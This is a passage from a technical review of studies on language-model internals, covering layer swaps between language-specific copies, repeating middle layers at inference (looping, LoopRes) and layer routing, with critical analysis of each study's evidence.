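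These values are all high, so Ng subtracted the mean of the four hidden states at each layer. Language then mattered most in layers 0 to 5, and content from about layer 10 to 50. From about layer 55, the hidden states became specific to each language again. Ng interprets these phases as encoding, reasoning in a universal format, and decoding.

The subtraction exaggerates the contrast. The four remaining vectors $v_1, \dots, v_4$ must add up to zero. If they have equal lengths, their six similarities must therefore add up to a fixed number:

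$$\sum_{i<j} \cos(v_i, v_j) = -2$$

When the two pairs of translations become more alike, the other four pairs must become less alike on average. Ng takes the opposite movement of these curves as a sign that the model actively separates content from language, but this arithmetic explains some of the movement.

The sentences differ in style as well as subject, and none requires reasoning. There are only four of them, so the result illustrates the findings of Wu and colleagues but adds little independent evidence for them.

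### Later exchanges between languages

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, Bandarkar and Peng (2025) repeated the exchange with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. Averaged over these models and three languages (Swahili, Bengali and Telugu), MGSM accuracy rose from 19.0% to 21.5%. Training on both datasets together gave 20.4%. The advantage was statistically significant but small.

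They also tested more directly which layers mathematics training needs to change. Training all the layers raised average accuracy on the English problems from 78.4% to 80.1%. Training only the middle layers, with the first eight and last four frozen, raised it to 79.8%. Training only those outer layers gave 78.2%, no better than before training. This supports the view that fine-tuning improves mathematics through the middle layers, although the whole improvement was less than 2 percentage points.

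Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, exchanged a much narrower block of layers after much longer training. They trained six copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on about 10 billion tokens of long written solutions in a different language. They then put layers 13 to 22 of the English copy (relative depth 0.36–0.61) into the others. For Chinese, they used only layers 13 to 20.

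The table gives average accuracy in per cent on tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. The last column is for copies that receive questions in the same language but reason in English.

| Language | Own-language copy | With English middle layers | Reasoning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 |
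| Chinese | 70.8 | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 |

The combined models still reasoned in their own languages. In French, accuracy rose from 92.8% to 97.4% on MGSM and from 55.7% to 59.1% on AIME. A French version of the smaller SmolLM3-3B also improved overall, from 53.6% to 55.0%.

The position of the block mattered. Exchanging only early layers of the French copy helped little, and if the block extended past layer 22, the model started to reason in English. The Chinese copy was more sensitive, and with layers 13 to 22 from the English copy, about 60% of its solutions switched to English partway through.

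Lasbordes and colleagues also replaced the same ten layers in the French copy with those from the German or Chinese copy. The French copy's average score was 72.1% with the German layers and 72.3% with the Chinese layers, almost the same as with its own. Layers trained on German or Chinese solutions worked about as well on French ones, which is good evidence that the middle layers are largely independent of language.

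The English layers worked better, so the copies' middle layers are not fully equivalent. The researchers suggest that English training builds on a middle space that is already closest to English. The English layers may instead have worked better because the English copy learned from original solutions, while the others learned from machine translations that may have contained errors.

### Reinforcement learning for visual reasoning

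Li and colleagues exchanged layers between two stages of training instead of two languages. They studied three 28-layer models that answer questions about images. For each, they took a version fine-tuned on worked solutions and a later version also trained with reinforcement learning. They divided the layers into thirds (0–9, 10–18 and 19–27) and copied some of them from the later version into the earlier one.

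The table gives accuracy in per cent on MATH500 problems without images.

| Thirds from the later version | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 60 | 81 |
| First | 73 | 79 | 85 |
| Middle | 80 | 56 | 86 |
| Last | 73 | 64 | 84 |
| Middle and last | 81 | 61 | 85 |
| All | 78 | 62 | 88 |

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves reasoning through the middle and late layers. Copying both of these thirds of the layers raised the score in all three models by 1 to 4 points, but the largest gain in the table came from copying the first third of MMR1. In OpenMMReasoner, reinforcement learning had not improved the score, so there was no overall gain to transfer. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 problems per test, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

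Li and colleagues also repeated OpenMMReasoner's reinforcement learning with one third of the layers frozen. Ordinary training raised the reasoning score from 26% to 34%. The score also reached 34% with the late layers frozen, 36% with the early layers frozen and 38% with the middle layers frozen. These reasoning scores don't support the researchers' conclusion that changes to the late layers are necessary. The late layers may matter more for combining images with reasoning, where freezing them lowered the score from 29% to 27%.

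The main evidence that reasoning happens in the late layers is therefore the removal experiment, in which mathematics depended most on the last third of the layers. Yet both stages of training changed the weights most in the middle third.

### Why the improved layers may not be the ones that calculate

Fine-tuning changes weights where doing so reduces errors on the training examples. A layer that already works well may hardly change, even if the model can't calculate without it. This would also explain how the critical layers can stay the same after further training.

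Removing layer 15 from Llama 3.1 8B destroys most of the model's mathematical ability. But in one of the mathematics-tuned copies that Bandarkar and colleagues trained, fewer than 0.1% of the rows in one of layer 15's feed-forward matrices changed noticeably, compared with 48% in layer 31. Undoing the training in layers 30 and 31 did no harm, so a large change in a layer doesn't show that the new skill is located there.

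Song and colleagues found that layers 6, 23 and 35 were the most important for GSM8K in the released Qwen3-8B. None of these is among the exchanged layers, 13 to 22. The two results are compatible, because the French copy kept its own layers 6, 23 and 35 when it received the English block. Perhaps those layers are essential for writing a correct solution, while the exchanged ones improve how the model plans it.

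Fine-tuning on word problems may teach a model to set out its steps more reliably without making it better at arithmetic. None of these exchange studies separated planning errors from calculation errors, so their scores don't show which skills transferred with the layers.

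## Running the middle layers a second time

If the middle layers can use each other's output, a model could run some of them twice, which might help it reason. In an earlier example, a model needed 24 as an intermediate result, but the 24 became available only at layer 40, after layers 30 to 35, which could add, had already run. If layer 40's output went back into layer 30, those layers would run again with the 24 in the stream.

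This kind of looping needs no new weights and, in its simplest form, no training. Running $m$ of a model's $N$ layers a second time multiplies the computation per token by about $(N+m)/N$.

### Seven repeated layers in Qwen2-72B

In mid-2024, Ng duplicated seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B without changing any weights. The resulting model ranked first on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of models. Ng had chosen the layers using different tests (hard arithmetic questions and EQ-Bench, which measures emotional intelligence), so the leaderboard was a fair check on the choice.

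*LLM Neuroanatomy II* repeats the search on the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. Ng duplicated each of the 2,080 possible blocks of consecutive layers and tested each version on 16 arithmetic questions and 16 emotional-intelligence scenarios. Duplicating layers 24 to 34 gave the best result. It raised the arithmetic score by 0.12, from 0.88 to almost 1, and the emotional-intelligence score by 0.09. With so many blocks and so few questions, the best result is probably due in part to luck.

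Ng then tested 397 of the most promising arrangements on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 emotional-intelligence scenarios. Some arrangements repeated several separate blocks, or one layer many times. The table shows the four arrangements for which no other was both smaller and better.

| Layers repeated | Extra layers | Gain in arithmetic | Gain in emotional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.095 |
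| 31–33 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 30–34 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| 26–33 | 8 | 0.028 | 0.101 |

The best arithmetic gain in the table is less than a quarter of the earlier one and amounts to about three questions out of 120. The gain in emotional intelligence held up much better, perhaps partly because the model had more room to improve there, since its score on the 16 original scenarios was only 0.74.

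Ng concludes that layers 30 to 34 contain a circuit that performs a complete reasoning operation. The table provides little support for this, because repeating layer 33 alone gives 94% of the emotional-intelligence gain from repeating eight layers. The arithmetic questions cover only products, square roots and cube roots, so they do not test whether a second pass helps with problems that combine several results.

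### Smaller steps through the same layers

Other researchers found that simply repeating layers usually makes a model worse. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, tried to avoid this by weakening each pass. Let $F(x)$ be everything that a run of layers adds to the stream $x$, so that an ordinary pass gives $x + F(x)$. They replaced this single step with $K$ smaller ones:

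$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K} F(x_k)$$

With $K = 2$, the result is

$$x + \tfrac{1}{2}F(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}F\big(x + \tfrac{1}{2}F(x)\big)$$

If the layers added the same vector on both passes, the looped output would equal the ordinary output. The loop therefore changes the output only to the extent that the layers respond differently to a half-updated stream. The main method also averages the looped output with the ordinary one, which keeps the result even closer to what the later layers received in training.

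Looping about four layers worked best, usually at a relative depth of 0.45–0.60. The largest gain was on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 57.1% to 59.8%. Across 45 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose by more than 0.3 points in 27, fell by more than 0.3 points in six, and changed by 0.3 points or less in the other 12. Longer loops lowered accuracy. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, looping four layers raised average accuracy on 16 tasks by 0.55 points, but looping six lowered it by 0.82 points and looping all 28 lowered it by 27.7 points.

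Chen and colleagues say they used one recipe without tuning it for each test. But they list different layers and numbers of passes for the same model, and describe each setting as the best found for that test. The reported gains are therefore probably somewhat too high. They ran a fairer check on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, fixing the layers in advance. Its accuracy rose by 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and by less than a point on most other tests where it improved, but fell by 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond.

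The researchers explain the method as a more accurate way to follow a smooth curve, which an ordinary layer approximates with one large step (Euler's method). If so, standard methods that follow curves more accurately should work even better, but the three that the researchers tried did worse, and they acknowledge that the looped layers do not behave like a smooth curve. The later layers also learned to use the result of the single large step, so a more exact solution would not obviously suit them better. The smaller steps may work mainly because they limit the change.

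The method needed an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks. On a second pass through the block, the router can send a token to different networks because the hidden state has changed slightly. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated each layer before moving on to the next. In the Moonlight model, this turned a loss of 1.45 points on the harder ARC questions into a gain of 0.51.

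Some results suggest that mathematics benefits most. In Qwen3-4B-Base, one version of the loop raised accuracy by 5.9 points on MMLU's college physics questions and by 5.6 on high-school mathematics, while overall accuracy hardly changed. But these are the largest gains among 57 subjects, and the physics gain comes from about six questions. In the instruction-tuned model, accuracy also rose by 6 points on general facts and 4 on professional medicine.

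In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with Gemma 2 and Llama 3 8B. They first looped every possible block of Gemma 2 2B at full strength, and every version scored below the unmodified model on WinoGrande. They then averaged the hidden states from successive passes. For each model, they chose the layers that gave the best WinoGrande score and used the same layers for the other tests. These layers were again at roughly 40–60% of the depth.

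Most of the gains were under one point. On GSM8K, simple averaging raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.0% in Gemma 2 2B and from 68.46% to 68.52% in the 9B model, with standard errors of more than a point. Llama improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the study includes no GSM8K result for it.

As a control, Lys and colleagues replaced the change caused by the loop with random noise of the same size. The noise usually gave slightly lower accuracy than the loop, so the direction of the change seems to matter. But the noise barely harmed the models, which suggests that averaging had removed most of the second pass's effect.

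### Why a repeated block does less harm than copies of one layer

In Llama 2, replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer reduced scores to the level of guessing. Repeating a block disrupts the model less, because it keeps every layer's computation and creates only one new connection between layers. If layers 30 to 34 run twice, layer 30 receives layer 34's output once, but every other layer still receives the output of the layer before it. With 15 copies in a row, the same layer receives its own output 14 times.

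The repeated block also changes the stream's direction less. In the earlier example, the stream $x$ had length 10, and five different layers each added a vector of length 3, at right angles to the stream and to each other. Let $s$ be the sum of these five vectors, so that the next layer normally receives $x + s$. The table compares this with what it receives if each layer adds its own vector again, unchanged, every time it runs.

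| Layers run | Stream that leaves them | Length | Cosine similarity with $x + s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five different layers, once | $x + s$ | 12.0 | 1 |
| The same five layers, twice | $x + 2s$ | 16.7 | 0.94 |
| The same five layers, two half-strength passes | $x + s$ | 12.0 | 1 |
| Five copies of one layer | $x + 5v$ | 18.0 | 0.67 |

Here $v$ is the vector that the copied layer adds. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a second pass can leave the stream much closer to its usual direction than copies do, even though it runs more layers.

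In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) found that repeating seven middle layers of Qwen3-8B at full strength lowered its MATH500 accuracy from 76.3% to 54.0%. Ng's full-strength repeats helped Qwen2-72B and Qwen3.5-27B, which have 80 and 64 layers, compared with 36 in Qwen3-8B. If each layer changes the stream less in deeper models, as Csordás and colleagues' comparison of two Qwen models suggests, repeating a few layers would also change it less. This could explain the different results, but no study has tested it directly.

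Repeating layers could disrupt a calculation, as in the earlier example of three pens at $4 each and a notebook at $5. Layer B adds 12 to the product, and layer C adds the product plus 5 to the total. One pass gives the correct total of 17. A second full-strength pass raises the product to 24 and the total to 46. Two half-strength passes give the correct product, 12, but the wrong total, 20.

Repeating the middle layers helps only if the second pass can do something the first could not, as when the 24 becomes available too late for the first pass to use it. Repetition would also do less harm if layers added little when their result was already in the residual stream.

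### Comparing a loop with its alternatives

A looped model may outperform the original even if the extra computation could be better used another way. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore propose two tests, and a loop is worthwhile only if the looped model does better in both. The equal-parameter test compares it with the same model without a loop, after identical training. The equal-compute test compares it with the best result an unlooped model can achieve using no more computation than the looped model, for example by writing longer answers.

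The first test used frozen Qwen3-8B with a weakened loop over seven middle layers and extra passes through one feed-forward network. Together, these changes increased the compute per token by about 25%. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 89.4% to 91.4% ($p = 0.06$). If these changes made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. On MATH500, accuracy rose only from 76.0% to 76.6% ($p = 0.74$).

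Qwen3-14B without a loop took about 1.3 times as long as the looped 8B model. It scored significantly higher on MATH500, at 80.2%, and about the same on GSM8K. When Sukthanker and Cameron briefly trained Qwen3-8B with and without a similar loop, the two versions scored within one point of each other on every benchmark. A little ordinary training can evidently produce much of the improvement that the loop had produced.

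They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5 base models on written reasoning, again with and without a loop. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The longer training used four to five times as many tokens. Its five tests are GSM8K, MATH500, two years of AIME, and GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Training | Tests | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | Short | GSM8K, MATH500 | 44.2 | 48.3 |
| 4B | Short | GSM8K, MATH500 | 82.7 | 82.3 |
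| 9B | Short | GSM8K, MATH500 | 86.5 | 85.9 |
| 4B | Long | Five tests | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| 9B | Long | Five tests | 67.6 | 66.3 |

Only the smallest model, at 0.8B parameters, improved. Small models often repeat themselves until they run out of tokens, and some of the gain came from finishing more answers. The model finished 76% of its GSM8K answers with the loop and 72% without it. Among the problems that both versions finished, the looped version was still more accurate, at 79.1% against 75.6%.

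Budget forcing, a rule that makes the model stop reasoning and write an answer shortly before the token limit, fixes the same problem without a loop. It raised the unlooped model's average to about 54%, above the looped model's 48% without the rule. When both versions used the rule, the looped one still scored higher in the equal-compute test, 57.3% to 54.8%, so the loop also helped in some other way.

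The tests were hard enough for a gain in the larger models to show. On AIME, the unlooped 9B model scored about 12 points higher than the 4B one, but adding a loop to the 4B model changed its AIME scores by less than a point. By a rough estimate, the loop would have needed to raise the average on the five tests by about 2.5 points to match the gain from using the same computation in a larger model.

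In the long training runs, an automatic search selected the eight layers to loop, and these were near the start of the network rather than in the middle. Another method, anchored recurrent depth, looped eight layers around the middle of the 4B model while training it to keep its one-pass predictions close to the original. This loop did not help the model either. When this training came before the model learned to write out its reasoning, the looped version scored 58.7% and the control 59.2%. When it came afterwards, the scores were 51.0% and 60.3%.

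### Converting a model with much more training

Loops may need more training than this. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted three models of about one billion weights into looped models. In the 22-layer TinyLlama, they kept the first four layers, removed the next six, looped the next eight, and kept the last four. At the start of each pass, a trained matrix combined the previous pass's output with the output of the first four layers, so the looped layers kept access to the original text.

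During training, the number of passes varied at random around an average of four. McLeish and colleagues trained the model on 52 billion tokens of general, instruction and mathematics data, then compared it with an ordinary TinyLlama trained on the same data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | One pass | 32 passes | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.5 | 51.2 | 45.2 |
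| MATH | 9.7 | 14.2 | 12.8 |
| MMLU | 36.2 | 44.8 | 44.4 |
| ARC, harder questions | 31.6 | 37.7 | 36.5 |
| HellaSwag | 51.5 | 60.4 | 60.3 |
| WinoGrande | 56.7 | 60.5 | 59.6 |

The looped model has about 73% as many weights outside the embeddings as the ordinary one, yet it scored 6 points higher on GSM8K. Its largest lead on any other test was 2.7 points, on the easier ARC questions. This fits the idea that repeated computation particularly helps mathematics. But GSM8K and MATH are also the only tests where the model writes out a solution, so the loop may partly help with writing long answers. The low scores after one pass are little evidence of the value of looping, because the model was trained to use several passes.

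Using 32 passes takes much more computation, because each token goes through 264 layers, counting repeats, compared with 22 in the ordinary model. McLeish and colleagues found that similar looped models, trained only on mathematics, were competitive for the same amount of inference computation when they used fewer passes.

### Mathematics, common sense and adaptive loops

In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) trained small 12-layer models from scratch. Each layer could repeat several times before passing its output on, and a small trained network determined when to stop. They measured how well the models predicted the text of correct answers, using bits per byte, where lower is better.

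| Model | Mathematics, bits per byte | Common sense, bits per byte | Common sense, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 12 layers | 2.163 | 0.859 | 47.7% |
| Up to three passes per layer | 1.687 | 0.813 | 50.1% |
| Ordinary, 36 layers | 1.801 | 0.780 | 52.3% |

Looping reduced the mathematics figure by 22% and the common-sense figure by 5%. The 36-layer model needed about as much computation as three passes through every layer, but did better only on common sense. Frey and colleagues suggest that looping helps a model work with information, while extra layers give it more room to store knowledge. Adding a trained memory to the looped model raised common-sense accuracy to as much as 51.1%, which fits this explanation.

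The evidence is preliminary. The models have only about 200 million weights, and better prediction of mathematical text does not mean they solve more problems. Their training data was educational web text, and the ordinary model was much worse at predicting mathematics than common-sense answers, so mathematics had more room to improve. The models also repeated their later layers most, not their middle ones.

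### Larger gains with LoopRes

The largest gains for existing models come from LoopRes, a method Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals*. They fine-tuned models on mathematics and code while running the middle half of the layers three times and the rest once, which takes twice the usual computation.

In an ordinary loop, each pass starts from the final output of the previous one. LoopRes instead divides the looped layers into blocks and gives each layer a weighted mix of recent block outputs. Let $v_s$ be one such output. Its weight is

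$$\alpha_s = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_s + q_{\text{loop}}^\top k_s^{\text{loop}})}{\sum_{s'} \exp(q^\top k_{s'} + q_{\text{loop}}^\top k_{s'}^{\text{loop}})}$$

The vector $k_s$ depends on the content of $v_s$, and $k_s^{\text{loop}}$ is a trained label for the block and pass that produced $v_s$. The two $q$ vectors are trained for the receiving layer and determine which outputs it favors. The labels help because successive passes through a block produce outputs too similar to distinguish easily by content alone. Each layer can use outputs only from the current and previous pass, so it cannot skip recent passes and draw directly on earlier ones.

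Qwen3-1.7B-Base fine-tuned without a loop averaged 43.2% on seven mathematics and code tests. It averaged 49.0% with a simpler loop over the middle half of the layers and 55.8% with LoopRes, a relative gain of 29% over the unlooped model. MATH500 accuracy rose from 73.4% to 84.0%. Doubling the computation again raised the LoopRes average only to 57.8%.

Larger models improved too. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five harder mathematics and code tests.

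| Model | Fine-tuned without a loop | LoopRes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 55.1 | 60.6 |

This differs from Sukthanker and Cameron's result for 4B and 9B models, but the experiments were set up differently. Their looped models used 25–29% more computation and were fine-tuned on at most half a billion tokens. LoopRes doubled the computation and added new connections between layers, and its 1.7B model was trained on 3.1 billion tokens. The 4B LoopRes model also outscored the unlooped 8B model, which uses about as much computation per token. LoopRes therefore seems to be worth the extra computation in at least some larger models.

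Some of the gain may still come from finishing more answers within the limit of about 32,000 tokens. The looped 1.7B model wrote about 15,300 tokens per question, compared with 18,000 for the unlooped one. Zhao and colleagues did not report a comparison with budget forcing. They also tested only mathematics and code, so their results do not show whether looping helps these tasks more than others.

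These results also don't show that the middle is the best place for a loop. Among eight other looped designs, the three that repeated the middle half of the layers had average scores between 43.8% and 49.0% at twice the usual computation. The five that repeated all the layers had average scores between 42.9% and 49.2%.

### Letting a model choose its layers

Library of Layers, the design by Rahmani and colleagues that uses different layer orders for different puzzle strategies, selects which layers to run instead of repeating a fixed loop. A version with 360 million weights runs four fixed layers, then makes 16 selections from a shared set of layers, then runs four more fixed layers. It can select one layer several times and leave others out.

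The model divides the text into short windows of tokens and chooses a layer for each window at every step, so the order of layers can vary within a problem. Each choice uses only information from earlier windows, except in the first window. All tokens in a window share a layer. When each token could have its own, training became unstable, because attention then compared vectors that different layers had produced with different weights. Layers can therefore share a residual stream but use different formats inside attention.

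During training in the sudoku experiment, only the router received a label for the strategy to use. The researchers then recorded the typical layer choices for each strategy, removed the label, and forced the model to use those choices on new puzzles. The model followed the intended strategy almost every time. The same method worked on mazes, where the strategies share a written format and differ only in the order in which they explore cells. The choice of layers therefore affected the procedure, not just the notation.

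This control did not clearly improve mathematical ability. When Rahmani and colleagues trained models with one billion weights on mathematics data, Library of Layers performed about as well as ordinary transformers that used the same amount of computation. The model could use any layer at any step but mostly used each layer at neighbouring depths, so a flexible order does not mean that every layer is equally useful at every depth.

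### What a useful loop says about location

The best place for a loop in a frozen model is often, but not always, near the middle. The table lists the layers that the studies selected based on accuracy or perplexity on reasoning text.

| Model | Number of layers | Layers repeated | Relative depth | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 26–33 | 0.41–0.52 | Accuracy |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 36 | 15–18 | 0.42–0.50 | Accuracy |
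| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 13–19 | 0.36–0.53 | Perplexity |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 32 | 1–8 | 0.03–0.25 | Perplexity |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 32 | 0–7 | 0–0.22 | Perplexity |

Sukthanker and Cameron found that looping layers from around the middle worsened perplexity in the two smallest Qwen3.5 models listed. Ng's results for the 27B model suggest the opposite, so findings differ even within one model family.

Perplexity can also be misleading. In Qwen3-1.7B, one loop lowered perplexity by 17%, but raising the softmax temperature of the intact model lowered it by 27%. The loop had mostly made an overconfident model less certain, and it reduced MATH500 accuracy from 68.2% to 59.2%. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore compared each version at its own best temperature. The last three rows of the table use this measure.

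If repeating a block improves accuracy, the block's first layer must be able to use the output of its last layer. That is good evidence for a shared format, especially in a frozen model, which cannot adapt to the loop. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons in that block, since a loop may work best in the middle only because repetition does the least damage there. Sukthanker and Cameron moved a seven-layer loop through Qwen3-8B. Starting it in the first seven layers destroyed the model's abilities, starting it at layers 8 to 16 helped, and starting it later had little effect or did harm.

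The best layers to repeat may not be the ones that mathematics depends on most. In Qwen3-8B, the repeated block, layers 13 to 19, contains none of the three layers that Song and colleagues found most important for GSM8K. It does fall within the block of layers that, when taken from the English version of the model, improved the versions for other languages.

If a second pass does not improve results, the repeated layers may still be involved in reasoning, because they could finish a calculation on the first pass. Gains after training are even harder to interpret, because training can move new computations into the repeated layers.

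A more direct test would use a frozen model and questions with one-token answers. Researchers could loop the same number of layers at different depths and measure accuracy on factual questions and on arithmetic problems with one, two or three operations. If the loop provides missing reasoning steps, it should help most with problems that need several intermediate results. Similar gains on factual questions and one-step problems would suggest that the loop improves predictions more generally.
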